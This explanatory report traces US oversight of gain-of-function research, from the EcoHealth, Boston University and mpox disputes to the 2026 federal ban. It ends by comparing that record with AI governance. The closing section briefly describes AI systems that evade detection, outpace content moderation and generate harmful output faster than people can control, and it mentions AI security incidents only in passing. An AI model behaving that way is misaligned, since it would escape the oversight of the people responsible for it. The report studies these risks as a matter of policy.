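The Republican chairman of the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic said at a hearing in May 2024 that EcoHealth had used public money to "facilitate risky gain-of-function research". The subcommittee's Democratic staff agreed with many criticisms of EcoHealth's reporting and honesty. Richard Ebright, the Rutgers biologist who had complained of lapses in P3CO oversight, argued that the grant's 2019 summary "unequivocally required" review, according to The Daily Signal's *US Grant to Wuhan Lab on Bat-Based Coronaviruses Didn’t Get Review*.

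Part of this disagreement comes from the broad and narrow meanings of "gain of function". Building a hybrid virus with a new property fits the broad meaning, but whether the pause applied depended on what results someone could reasonably have expected, and a surprising result in mice does not prove that it was foreseeable.

### Boston University and the money behind the experiment

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University posted a study of why the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus caused milder disease than the original strain. They gave the original virus Omicron's spike, a protein on its surface, and tested the hybrid in mice that are unusually sensitive to COVID-19. The hybrid killed 80 percent of the mice, while the original strain had killed 100 percent in earlier research, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times*. The *Daily Mail*'s headline about a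 "new deadly Covid strain with an 80 percent kill rate" made a result in sensitive mice sound like a threat to people.

Emily Erbelding, the NIH official who had discussed the handling of Sutton's ferret proposal, said the university should have raised the experiments with NIH beforehand. Cristantiello (2022) quotes her saying that a review by the HHS committee was "what the framework lays out and that's what we would have done".

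The university denied that it had any duty to disclose the work. In *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* (2022), published on its research news site, The Brink, it argued that it had paid for the experiments itself and that they involved no gain of function. P3CO covered proposals for HHS funding, so the first argument, if correct, would be enough to support that denial.

The scientists had weakened that argument by citing five NIH grants in their paper. NIH wrote to ask how the grants related to the experiments. The university answered that two had paid for shared instruments and that the other three had been cited by mistake, according to The Brink's *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request after False Stories*. NIAID agreed that it had not funded the research. It was still unclear whether the university had to report how it used tools and methods that NIAID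 had supported. The leader of the Boston team told the health news outlet STAT that it was "a murky world", as quoted by Offord in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*.

If any earlier federal support creates a duty to report, a laboratory that once bought a microscope with an NIH grant might have to clear unrelated experiments years later. If only direct funding of an experiment creates that duty, a laboratory can develop its methods with public money and then use its own money for the experiment that would have needed review. Nobody has shown that Boston University chose its funding to avoid review.

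The claim that there was no gain of function depends on which virus is used for comparison. Achenbach (2023) explained in *Lab-leak fears are putting virologists under scrutiny* that the hybrid was slightly less deadly than the original strain in these mice but much deadlier than Omicron. The university compared it with the original strain, which supplied most of the hybrid. A reviewer worried about an outbreak in 2022 might have chosen Omicron, because a virus that spread like Omicron and was as severe as the original would have been worse than either. The mouse deaths could not show whether the hybrid would spread like Omicron in people.

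The university's biosafety committee, which includes community members, and the Boston Public Health Commission both approved the work. Both checked whether the laboratory could do the research safely, whereas P3CO's reviewers would also have considered whether its benefits justified the risks.

NIH told Becker's Hospital Review that it was examining whether its grants policy applied and whether the experiments met the criteria for review (*NIH to probe Boston University's research involving lab-made COVID-19 strain*). It does not appear to have published an answer to either question. Zimmer and Mueller treated the episode as evidence of loopholes in the federal rules. That is fairer than concluding that the university evaded the rules, since a laboratory cannot easily comply with a duty when its funder has not settled whether the duty exists.

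### The mpox proposal

In a 2022 article in *Science*, Bernard Moss, a scientist at NIAID, described plans to insert genes from a more lethal version of the mpox virus (formerly called monkeypox) into a less deadly one. In June 2024, after a 17-month investigation, Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee accused health officials of deceiving them.

The US policies on dangerous research did not clearly cover the experiment. Neither the funding pause nor the DURC list included mpox, and P3CO did not yet exist when the proposal was approved in 2015. Mpox did not count as a potential pandemic pathogen under the later rules either, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans accuse HHS of lying about lethal mpox project*. Yet the committee's staff believed the hybrid could have killed 10 to 15 percent of the people it infected. P3CO's wording might have covered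 such a virus if it was also likely to spread widely, but not if officials considered only the starting virus.

The Washington Examiner reported that NIAID employed the scientist and that its own biosafety committee approved the experiment in June 2015. U.S. Right to Know's *Fauci’s institute hid mpox gain-of-function plans from Congress and the media* instead attributes the approval to NIH's institutional review board. Such boards normally oversee research on human subjects, so the biosafety committee seems more likely to have approved it.

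When committee staff asked about the experiment in October 2022, officials and Moss insisted that it was hypothetical and had never taken place. Axios (2024) reported that HHS repeatedly denied that anyone had approved the experiment, then admitted that the team had received approval. The committee's staff called this a "deliberate, prolonged effort to deceive" that was possibly criminal, according to The Hill's *House GOP says health officials misled investigation of mpox research*.

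The approval and the incorrect denials are documented, but the intent to deceive is an allegation by one party's staff. U.S. Right to Know exaggerates when it claims that NIAID concealed the plans for nearly nine years, because Moss described them to a magazine in 2022.

There is no public evidence that anyone carried out the experiment. The staff did not claim to have any, but said they needed more evidence to be confident that it had not happened. Their caution was reasonable, because the officials who denied the experiment had been wrong about whether it was approved. Laboratory notebooks and an inventory of stored viruses would be better evidence than another statement. In July 2024, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee demanded documents and interviews by 8 August and threatened a subpoena (*E&C Republicans Press HHS and NIH over Withheld Documents*, 2024).

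The staff also proposed moving the final decision on gain-of-function research from NIH to a "wholly independent" body, according to ASCP's *House Republicans Pushing To Crack Down On “Gain-Of-Function” Research By NIH* (2024). That would address NIAID's conflict of interest, but the body would have had no reason to see the mpox proposal unless the rules covered mpox.

### How work left the system

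These cases involve five ways for research to avoid outside review, often in combination.

| Route | What is documented | What is alleged or unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement over wording | NIAID and its critics read the rules differently on EcoHealth; Boston University and an NIH official disagreed about disclosure | Which reading was right |
| Self-classification | NIAID relied on EcoHealth's prediction; Boston University decided for itself; NIAID approved its own scientist's proposal | Whether an outside reviewer would have decided differently |
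| Missing reports | EcoHealth's report was nearly two years late, and NIH did not ask for it until July 2021 | That EcoHealth held it back to hide the results |
| Other funding | Boston University paid for its coronavirus experiments | That anyone used private money in order to avoid review |
| Work abroad | NIH could not obtain the Wuhan notebooks | That US researchers moved experiments abroad to escape the rules |

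The EcoHealth grant is poor evidence for the last allegation, because the Wuhan institute was already part of the project before the pause began. The case does show how little a US agency can do when a foreign laboratory stops cooperating. The ten-year debarment cut off the institute's US federal funding but did not get it to hand over the notebooks.

In a separate audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General found that NIH had not received 81 of 109 required audit reports from foreign grant recipients. These reports mainly cover finances and management, so their absence doesn't show that recipients were hiding experiments, but it suggests that NIH's failure to follow up with EcoHealth was not unusual.

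Each route needs a different remedy. A clearer definition would have helped Boston University decide whether to call NIH, but it would not have made EcoHealth file on time. The penalties the government introduced in 2026 might deter late reports, but they don't apply to laboratories that take no federal money. Self-classification is harder to remove because the scientists proposing an experiment usually know most about what it might produce. Someone else can still check their classification, as NIAID did in 2016, and insist on seeing the results.

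NIAID staff found the EcoHealth hybrids through routine oversight in 2016, when they read a progress report. The other two disputes became public because scientists described their work in a paper and in a magazine interview. A researcher who wanted to avoid attention would have done neither, so these cases are weak evidence of how often work escaped review.

An anonymous claim that researchers ignored the pause has much weaker support than any of these cases. Confirming it would require identifying a laboratory that knew the pause covered its experiments and continued them with federal money. The audits and HHS memoranda on EcoHealth do not identify one. Some researchers are documented as having complied. For example, Baric stopped his MERS experiments when NIH asked, and NIAID redirected the money for the two bird flu projects. Those researchers knew that NIH was watching them, so their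 behaviour does not rule out violations elsewhere. The Wuhan hybrids are the closest match to the claim. The laboratory reportedly built them during the pause and before NIH knew, but NIAID then decided that the pause did not cover them.

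## 2024 to 2026: from case-by-case review to prohibition

In May 2024 the White House published a single policy to replace the separate DURC and P3CO rules. Officials could still approve a risky experiment if its benefits justified the danger. President Donald Trump abandoned that principle a year later. Since July 2026 the government's policy has been to fund no dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. The body that was to review doubtful cases did not exist when the White House announced the ban.

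### A policy that came too late

The 2024 policy divided research into two categories. Category 1 was DURC, and Category 2, which replaced P3CO, covered research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The U.S. government's guidance set out how funding agencies should review both categories and provided for a further review of Category 2 research by a multidisciplinary department-level group.

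The policy covered more research than the old rules, and universities had trouble preparing for it. COGR, an association of research institutions, and ABSA, the biosafety officers' association, together took questions and concerns to NIH and the White House. Their members were most anxious to see NIH's plans, because NIH funds most of the covered research. Critics of the research complained that funding agencies such as NIH would still decide which experiments qualified for tougher scrutiny, as Reason reported, so the conflict of interest at the referral step would remain.

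NIH issued its plan on 10 January 2025 for a policy due to take effect on 6 May. Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May, and NIH withdrew the plan two days later in its *Implementation Update* (2025). Reason dates the policy's suspension to January, but in May NIH was still describing the policy as about to take effect. Either way, nobody found out whether broader case-by-case review would have worked better than P3CO, which had examined four projects.

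### How expert self-regulation lost political support

Biologists had a tradition of setting their own limits. In 1974 the National Academy of Sciences called for a pause on experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Scientists complied voluntarily, and a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on principles for resuming the work. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* reports that some critics of Asilomar thought the scientists had caused needless alarm, while others thought the scientists had written their own guidelines to avoid government regulation and had given the public little say.

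The flu researchers who stopped their H5N1 work in 2012 followed the same tradition. For years afterwards, the dispute over their experiments stayed in scholarly journals and government committees, where specialists argued in technical language about risks and benefits. The New Atlantis essay, published shortly before Trump signed the order, argues that this was the wrong setting. It says that how much danger the public should accept for the sake of knowledge is a political and moral question, and that expertise in virology does not qualify anyone to decide it for everyone else.

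COVID-19 ended the specialists' control of the debate. The origin of the virus remains disputed, but opinions about it split along party lines, and gain-of-function research became part of the same political fight. By early 2025, according to the essay, the virologists who had defended the research were "completely sidelined".

The pandemic was only part of the reason for the move to prohibition. The EcoHealth case had given politicians documented oversight failures to cite, whatever the origin of the virus. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, had repeatedly introduced bills for independent oversight, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. Many of the strongest critics were also scientists. Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked in 2020 for most of the reviewers to come from outside government health agencies, and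 HHS had not made that change. Those who wanted funding agencies and the scientists they supported to keep control lost the argument. Experts who had spent a decade asking for stricter rules did not win either, because the White House wrote the new rules without the precise definitions they wanted.

### Executive Order 14292

In the order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), Trump accused the previous administration of allowing dangerous research with insufficient oversight. An accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), blamed decades of policies without adequate enforcement and promised that the order would not impede American innovation.

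The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It suspended federal funding for all other such research until a new policy was ready, and gave officials 120 days to write one.

The order's definition revived the seven effects in the 2012 DURC policy almost unchanged, but applied them more broadly. The 2012 policy had covered 15 listed agents and required a judgement that someone could directly misuse the results. The order covered any infectious agent or toxin if the research could have "significant societal consequences". It also dropped the 2012 policy's exception for work that defeated immunity or a vaccine for a good clinical or agricultural reason. Research that met the definition faced a funding ban, where the DURC policy had usually required only a plan to reduce the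 risk.

Lipsitch gave the order cautious support. He favoured stricter enforcement, more transparency, a clearer scope and an effort to reach privately funded research, all of which the order mentioned. In the Harvard Chan School's *Stricter rules on risky research welcomed—with caution*, he said he would have been "95% supportive" if the Bush or Biden administration had written it. He worried about how an administration that was cutting research funding and shrinking health agencies would carry it out. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also saw promising steps in the order but warned in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* that it threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics.

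### The suspensions of July 2025

NIH stopped accepting applications for DGOF research on 7 May 2025. On 18 June, in a second notice also titled *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH announced it would terminate DGOF projects in countries of concern and suspend the rest. Grantees had until 30 June to search their own work for any DGOF projects NIH had missed, including those receiving non-financial NIH support.

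NIH also announced that it would not consider exceptions. During the 2014 funding pause, Baric and other coronavirus researchers resumed their MERS mouse studies within two months because NIH could grant exceptions. In 2025, a researcher whose project NIH had put in the category by mistake could not seek an exception.

In July 2025 NIH suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, had also sent the White House a letter listing 172 more awards for possible suspension. The 2014 pause affected 21 projects over three years. The first round of suspensions in 2025 was about twice as large, and suspending every award on Memoli's list would have brought the total to about ten times the 2014 figure.

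The tuberculosis projects are the best test of the new definition because the earlier restrictions did not cover them. The 2014 pause applied only to work with three groups of viruses, and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis was not among the 15 DURC agents. NIH had flagged twelve of the suspended awards under the outcome that covers resistance to treatment and evasion of detection. According to Treatment Action Group, most of the studies used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or escape the immune system, while others were attempts to weaken it.

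The group argued that the studies posed little risk compared with tuberculosis itself, which kills about 1.3 million people a year. But a disease's death toll does not make every experiment on it safe. A better argument is that peer reviewers and safety committees had already approved the projects, and that NIH's own specialists had judged many of them harmless.

Those specialists worked at NIAID, the institute that had handled referrals under P3CO. They listed projects that might meet the definition and removed the ones they thought did not. Memoli overruled them. He added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they had deemed safe, according to a *Washington Post* report that Treatment Action Group cites. NIH defended this in a statement on X, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. It said that NIAID staff had "inappropriately made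 an assessment" of which projects were dangerous, that the order required them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, and that final decisions would follow once the White House had a policy.

NIH's own June notice had promised to suspend projects "meeting the definition", which someone had to assess for each project. NIH's position makes sense if the order instead suspended everything that might be DGOF research. Memoli had a reason to distrust the staff's judgement, since critics had long suspected NIAID of referring too few projects under P3CO. But removing that judgement altogether meant that NIH would certainly stop some safe projects in order to avoid missing risky ones.

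ASM (2025), the microbiologists' society, protested on behalf of 40 organisations in a letter to NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya. It wrote that the stop-work orders included tuberculosis methods that researchers had used safely for more than 40 years. Department of Agriculture grantees reported similar problems. The signatories included societies whose members had lost money, but the letter's complaint about inconsistent decisions matches NIH's own account of the dispute between Memoli and the NIAID staff.

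A short pause on a harmless project does little damage, but the new policy was more than ten months late. Officials were to finish it by early September 2025, and the White House approved it on 20 July 2026. The tuberculosis researchers spent the delay waiting for a definition that would determine whether they should have stopped.

### What the government now refuses to fund

The White House released the policy on 28 July. The government will not fund DGOF research, defined as any project that seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes and is capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences".

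The seven outcomes are those in the executive order, with small changes. They include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and a change in the hosts an agent infects. The outcome about making an agent more harmful now includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical life built from mirror images of natural molecules), and the one about making a population more susceptible now covers animals and plants as well as people.

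The outcomes alone would cover much of ordinary microbiology. A laboratory that grows bacteria alongside an antibiotic to see how resistance develops is already seeking one of them. Separating dangerous experiments from the rest therefore depends mostly on the test of societal consequences. The U.S. government defined these consequences as substantial harm to a critical system, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. One example is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Another is a trade loss affecting an important farm commodity, so an experiment can qualify without endangering people. Smaller effects on farming, tourism and health care can also qualify when combined.

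The government set no threshold for "substantial". It added in a footnote that where research contributes to medical countermeasures, officials should weigh that benefit against the possible harm. The footnote restores some of the balancing of risks and benefits that the prohibition was supposed to end, though a reader might take it for a minor clarification because it is part of the definition.

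"Potential DGOF research", the category below prohibited research, could produce one of the seven outcomes and have the same serious consequences. The government may fund it after an outside review. Under the policy's glossary, experts should expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This definition improves on P3CO, whose phrase "reasonably anticipated" HHS never defined. It would also answer Imperiale and Casadevall's old objection that any experiment with a live virus might produce a dangerous mutant.

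The upper boundary is less clear. An experiment with a non-trivial chance of a dangerous outcome goes to review, and one with a substantial risk loses its funding, but the policy gives no way to tell the two apart. Two specialists could agree that the chance was 10 percent and still disagree about which category applied.

The purpose of the review has also changed. P3CO's reviewers could accept the creation of an enhanced pathogen if they thought the benefits justified it. The new reviewers must make sure that a project will not become DGOF research. Researchers have to submit a plan that changes the experiment to rule out a prohibited result. If the dangerous result is the goal of the study, as it was in the ferret experiments, no such change is possible.

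### Attestations, reviewers and penalties

The lead scientist must first decide whether a proposal is DGOF or potential DGOF research and confirm the classification in writing. An official at the research institution then certifies the application. If the work might fall into either category, the scientist and an institutional review body of at least five members prepare a first analysis of risks and benefits. The funding agency checks the scientist's classification and can overrule it. If the agency is considering funding a potential DGOF project, the scientist and the institution must write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.

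A single government-wide review body then has 90 days, "to the extent practicable", to make a recommendation. Reviews can be faster, normally within 30 days, when a declared health or agricultural emergency or national security requires the research. The body must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The policy does not specify whether the names will be public. HHS withheld its reviewers' names under P3CO. The new body must also report publicly each year on its recommendations.

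Although the body is called "independent third-party," it will include government officials, and the funding agencies must set it up. It makes recommendations and the funding agency decides, as under P3CO. Reason noted in 2025 that moving the decision outside the department that funds the research would take an act of Congress.

The more important change is that the new body may audit negative attestations, in which a scientist has declared that a proposal falls outside the restricted categories. P3CO's reviewers could examine only the projects an agency sent them, so this check was missing when critics asked how many projects NIAID had wrongly cleared. The policy allows the body to audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations a year but sets no minimum, so it could audit none. Even at the maximum, a false attestation would have a three-in-four chance of escaping a random audit.

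Severe penalties are meant to make up for the limited chance of detection. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules may lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The government can treat one researcher's violation as the institution's. Funding agreements must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which could expose a university to liability under the False Claims Act.

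If an experiment unexpectedly appears to be DGOF research, the scientist must stop at once and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline removes the ambiguity about "immediate" notice that EcoHealth had exploited in its defence. A scientist can also lose funding for failing to recognise such a result, even if the mistake was honest. Because the categories are vague and a five-year ban is possible, a careful researcher has good reason to declare a doubtful project as potential DGOF or to choose a different subject. P3CO's reviewers saw very few projects, but the new body may have the opposite problem and have to review many harmless proposals in its 90 days.

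### Computer work and private money

The ban does not apply to purely computational research, including the design of a new form of a biological agent such as a more transmissible virus, unless the project involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy applies once a proposal for federal funding includes plans to make or modify the agent in a laboratory.

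The distinction is easy to apply, and computer files cannot infect people. It fits less well with the policy's own definition of harm, which includes information hazards, knowledge that could itself enable serious damage. The government left that problem for later. The White House science office will convene agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the policy does not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous biological projects.

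Privately funded research remains a larger gap. The government admitted in its first footnote that stopping all DGOF research in the United States would require further legislation. A working group will consider rules for privately funded research, and until then a company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight. A company that doesn't may have trouble getting federal funding later, but that is little deterrent if it doesn't plan to seek any.

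Universities with federal grants have less freedom, because they must check all their life-science research against the definitions of DGOF and potential DGOF. Each year they must report any privately funded work that meets either definition to their main federal funder. Had these rules applied in 2022, Boston University could still have used its own money to fund the experiment with its hybrid COVID-19 virus, but it would have had to assess the virus and report it if it met either definition.

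### Four experiments under three definitions

The table shows how the 2014 funding pause, P3CO and the 2026 policy apply to four kinds of experiment from the dispute. For the first three kinds, the entries for the two earlier policies draw on officials' decisions. Most of the 2026 entries are predictions based on the policy's wording.

| Experiment | Funding pause, 2014 | P3CO, 2017 | July 2026 policy |
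|---|---|---|---|
| Making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets | Covered | Covered; reviewers accepted two similar bird flu projects with changes | Almost certainly prohibited, since the aim is greater transmissibility |
| Adapting MERS to cause disease in mice | Covered, but NIH granted exceptions | Uncertain; probably not covered, since nobody expected it to spread better among people | Uncertain; it changes the virus's hosts, but serious harm to society is doubtful |
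| Building chimeric (hybrid) bat coronaviruses | Disputed; NIAID decided it was not covered | Disputed; NIAID again decided it was not covered | Prohibited in China; uncertain in the United States, where outside review is likely |
| Studying drug resistance in tuberculosis | Not covered | Uncertain; probably not covered, since resistance alone adds neither transmissibility nor virulence | Uncertain; resistance is a listed outcome, and NIH suspended such work in 2025 |

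Only the ferret experiments get a fairly clear answer under all three definitions. The policy change also matters most for them, because the government would once have considered funding them and now will not. For the other three experiments, the 2026 policy is broader than P3CO, but how it applies is harder to predict.

The treatment of the MERS mouse work depends heavily on the second test. Adapting the virus to mice fits at least one of the seven outcomes. If officials follow the reasoning that persuaded Inglesby in 2014, they will find no serious danger to society, because the altered virus becomes less suited to people. They may instead send the project to review or refuse it if they start from the fact that MERS kills over a third of the people known to have caught it.

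How the tuberculosis entry applies depends on what a study does. Comparing the genes of resistant bacteria from patients need not create new resistance, but breeding resistant bacteria in the laboratory does, and it then matters whether the strain could do substantial harm if it escaped. The definition NIH used to suspend the 2025 projects already included a test of societal consequences, which did not protect them. The 2026 policy explains the test more fully, which may help, but officials have not yet publicly applied it to a tuberculosis project.

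### Clear standard or vague ban

The government argues that some experiments are too dangerous to fund under any conditions, and that a rule forbidding them is better than another committee. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the explicit prohibition the first of its kind and said it kept a promise of strong and transparent oversight he made at his confirmation hearing. Officials also argue that the policy replaces what the government called "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with a single clear standard, and that it holds researchers, institutions and funding agencies accountable for their decisions.

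The policy replaces the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 with one document and gives every party a written duty that an auditor can check. It also stops the same officials from both promoting an experiment and deciding whether anyone else should review it. Its claim to set a clear standard is weaker, because it has moved the subjective decisions without removing them, and someone must still judge whether a risk is substantial and a consequence significant.

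ASM (2026) made that objection the day after the release. It called the line between DGOF and potential DGOF research "ambiguous as written" and warned that broad definitions combined with high penalties would hinder work on infectious disease. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that detects, prevents and treats illness. Better facilities would reduce accidents but would not stop someone from misusing published results, which the policy is also meant to address.

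Gigi Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins biosecurity expert who had opposed a wider definition in 2023, went further and said she thought the policy was "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). The policy's text offers little support for that claim about intent, since it expressly permits developing medical countermeasures. But the tuberculosis suspensions are good evidence that officials can chill research whether or not they intend to.

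Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, found the policy too vague to judge. He said that the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His view carries weight because he had wanted tighter control of these experiments since before the 2014 pause and had no reason to defend the old system. His assessment also fits the uncertain entries in the table. Under the same sentence of the policy, a lenient agency could decide that hardly any experiment threatens society as a whole, and a strict one could stop most work on drug resistance.

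### The deadlines

How strict the ban turns out to be therefore depends on the guidance and on the people who apply it. The policy set three main dates for putting them in place:

- **18 October 2026 (90 days):** federal agencies were to establish the single review body. It is unconfirmed whether they did.
- **17 November 2026 (120 days):** agencies were to issue guidance to research institutions, and officials were to draw up the list of foreign entities of concern. It is unconfirmed whether they met this date either.
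- **16 January 2027 (180 days):** research institutions must have their own review bodies and a designated contact for DGOF research. As of early December 2026, this deadline is still ahead.

The projects suspended in 2025 cannot resume until the review body and the guidance both exist. NIH said in a notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that it would then process the flagged projects under the new rules. In early September, before the first deadline, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described them as paused.

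Even the suspension's end date is open to interpretation. NIH's notice gives agencies 120 days to publish their guidance. The policy sets 120 days for the guidance to research institutions but allows departments 180 days for guidance on their own procedures. It keeps the suspension in force until departments have issued their guidance. On the longer timetable, a tuberculosis project that NIH stopped in July 2025 for a "temporary pause" could wait until January 2027 for its review to begin.

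## 2022 to 2026: what the pathogen record is taken to show about AI

In 2022 Nate Soares argued that if governments could not ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic, they would not restrain AI. Soares was then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Other writers have used the history of that research to argue for licensing AI developers, treating language models as dual-use research and setting federal "speed limits" on AI.

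### Soares's argument

Soares had advised colleagues in early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. By the following year he thought the practice run had failed. His argument has four premises:

1. COVID-19 killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, so governments had about as strong a warning as they could expect.
2. Gain-of-function research should be easy to stop, because few people do the disputed experiments, public money often pays for them and no large industry depends on them.
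3. Governments had nevertheless come nowhere near a global ban, and the US government was still funding the work.
4. AI is much harder to restrain, because far more money opposes restraint and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

He concluded that governments would not coordinate on AI, even if a smaller AI disaster warned them first.

The first premise depends on what the pandemic was a warning about. It was a warning about laboratories only to governments that suspected the virus came from one, and the virus's origin remains disputed. A government that believed the virus came from animals could reasonably have concentrated on surveillance and vaccines. A commenter on *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* quoted the writer Gwern, who made a related point about AI. Gwern wrote that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and that what alarms one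 person may look like a minor bug to another. This weakens Soares's premise but supports his conclusion, because if people could not agree on what a pandemic was a warning about, they may not agree about a misbehaving AI system either.

Critics replied that one case is weak evidence. They pointed to the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the repair of the Year 2000 computer bug and the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure their nuclear weapons. Soares's defenders answered that AI is harder than any of these, so they would want to see a government perform better than any government ever has. But on that view, even a prompt ban on gain-of-function research would not have been very reassuring, so the failure to pass one adds little to the argument. The argument then depends mostly on its fourth premise, which is about AI.

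In *OSINT BioGovernance Tool*, Klycheva, James and colleagues examined 21 biosecurity events and found that people usually recognised the warnings but rarely turned them into binding rules. This supports Soares only modestly, because the study was a hackathon project.

Another reply was that a government can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one, because different people run different offices. For example, the White House paused new funding within about four months of the 2014 laboratory accidents, but the government then took 38 months to put a review system in place.

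The critics also thought Soares, writing less than three years after the pandemic began, had judged too early. One wrote that campaigners expect a major reform to take six to ten years, with many failures along the way.

### What the bans of 2025 and 2026 change

The US government suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025 and prohibited it in July 2026. Soares's third premise is therefore out of date for the United States, which paid for the ferret studies. The prohibition came a little over six years after the pandemic began, within the range the campaigners would have expected.

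Much of the record still supports his view. The ban applies only to people who take US government money, and no global ban exists. The 2025 order only told officials to develop a strategy to "govern, limit and track" research without federal funding, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research*. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Urgent Need for an Overhaul of Global Biorisk Management* found laboratories at the highest level of containment in 23 countries, and reported that five countries had announced 19 more since the pandemic began, 15 of them in Russia. A new laboratory will not necessarily do dangerous experiments, but the US policy does not restrict what a Russian laboratory does with Russian money.

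The ban's scope is also disputed. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Nature* that the 2025 order was "defined in such a way that it bans all virology research". *Sun goes down on dangerous Gain of Folly research*, an essay from a group that campaigns against such experiments, replied that they are a tiny part of virology. That doesn't answer Gronvall's complaint, which was about how much research the definition would cover. In practice, the order stopped much less than all of virology, but it did stop a good deal of work that critics of the ferret studies had never worried about. Besides the tuberculosis projects, officials stopped antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

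On balance, the bans show that a government can act on this kind of risk, but they are little evidence against the claim about coordination. A government can stop awarding grants without getting another country to agree or fighting a major industry. Restricting AI capabilities would require at least one of these and probably both.

The reply that policy takes years is correct about biology, but it is discouraging for AI because capabilities are growing so quickly. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the length of the hacking tasks a leading model could complete alone was doubling every few months, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. At that rate, it would double many times before a six-year reform was finished.

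Soares's fourth premise has weakened slightly, because some of those with money in AI now say they want restraint. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for regulation of the industry in September 2026, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed the call. Sceptics suspect that this is marketing, and a company gives up little by calling for rules in general until a legislature proposes a specific one.

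### The comparison in politics

Joe Borelli, a consultant and former minority leader of the New York City Council, took a more hopeful view of government in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026). He argued that experts had pursued risky virus research, which the government funded without adequate safeguards, and that AI developers were now behaving the same way and had already had their own "lab leaks". He wrote that only the federal government could impose real limits. It should, in his view, require companies to report AI incidents and extend its order on AI cyber threats to systems that companies use only internally. He thought it might eventually also need a way to "pace" development, ideally together with China. He did not want a ban like the one in the July 2026 policy, which he mistakenly called an executive order.

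It is not settled that gain-of-function research caused the pandemic, though Borelli writes as if it were. His case for incident reporting doesn't depend on that claim, because EcoHealth filed a report nearly two years late and NIH lost its chance to judge the results promptly. The pathogen record is less help with pacing, which would slow AI development as a whole. The US restrictions applied only to some pathogen research, so they provide no evidence about how a general limit would work.

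Some virologists think the comparison makes the AI industry look better than it is. Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, retold recent AI security incidents as a satire in which viruses keep escaping from rival laboratories that regulate themselves. She pointed out that virology has rules at institutional, local, federal and sometimes international level. She overstated this by adding that virologists are not allowed to take catastrophic risks, since P3CO's reviewers could approve an enhanced pathogen if they thought the benefits justified it. But a laboratory that works with anthrax must register with the government and admit inspectors, and her basic complaint is that AI companies have faced nothing comparable.

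### Dual-use categories for language models

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023), Grinbaum and Adomaitis proposed applying the dual use research of concern (DURC) framework to AI. They saw nothing in the usual definition of DURC that limited it to biology, so they rewrote the seven DURC effects for AI.

| Effect in biology | Grinbaum and Adomaitis's version for AI |
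|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Produces persuasive disinformation or deepfakes, or strengthens cyberattacks |
| Defeats immunity or a vaccine | Outpaces countermeasures such as fact-checking and content moderation |
| Resists treatment or escapes detection | Behaves in ways that people cannot predict or detect |
| Spreads more easily | Disguises malicious code or text, and generates it faster than people can control |
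| Infects new hosts | Becomes cheap enough for many more people to misuse |
| Makes a population more susceptible | Makes people dependent on AI-generated content |
| Creates a new agent or revives an old one | Develops new abilities that lead to new kinds of harm |

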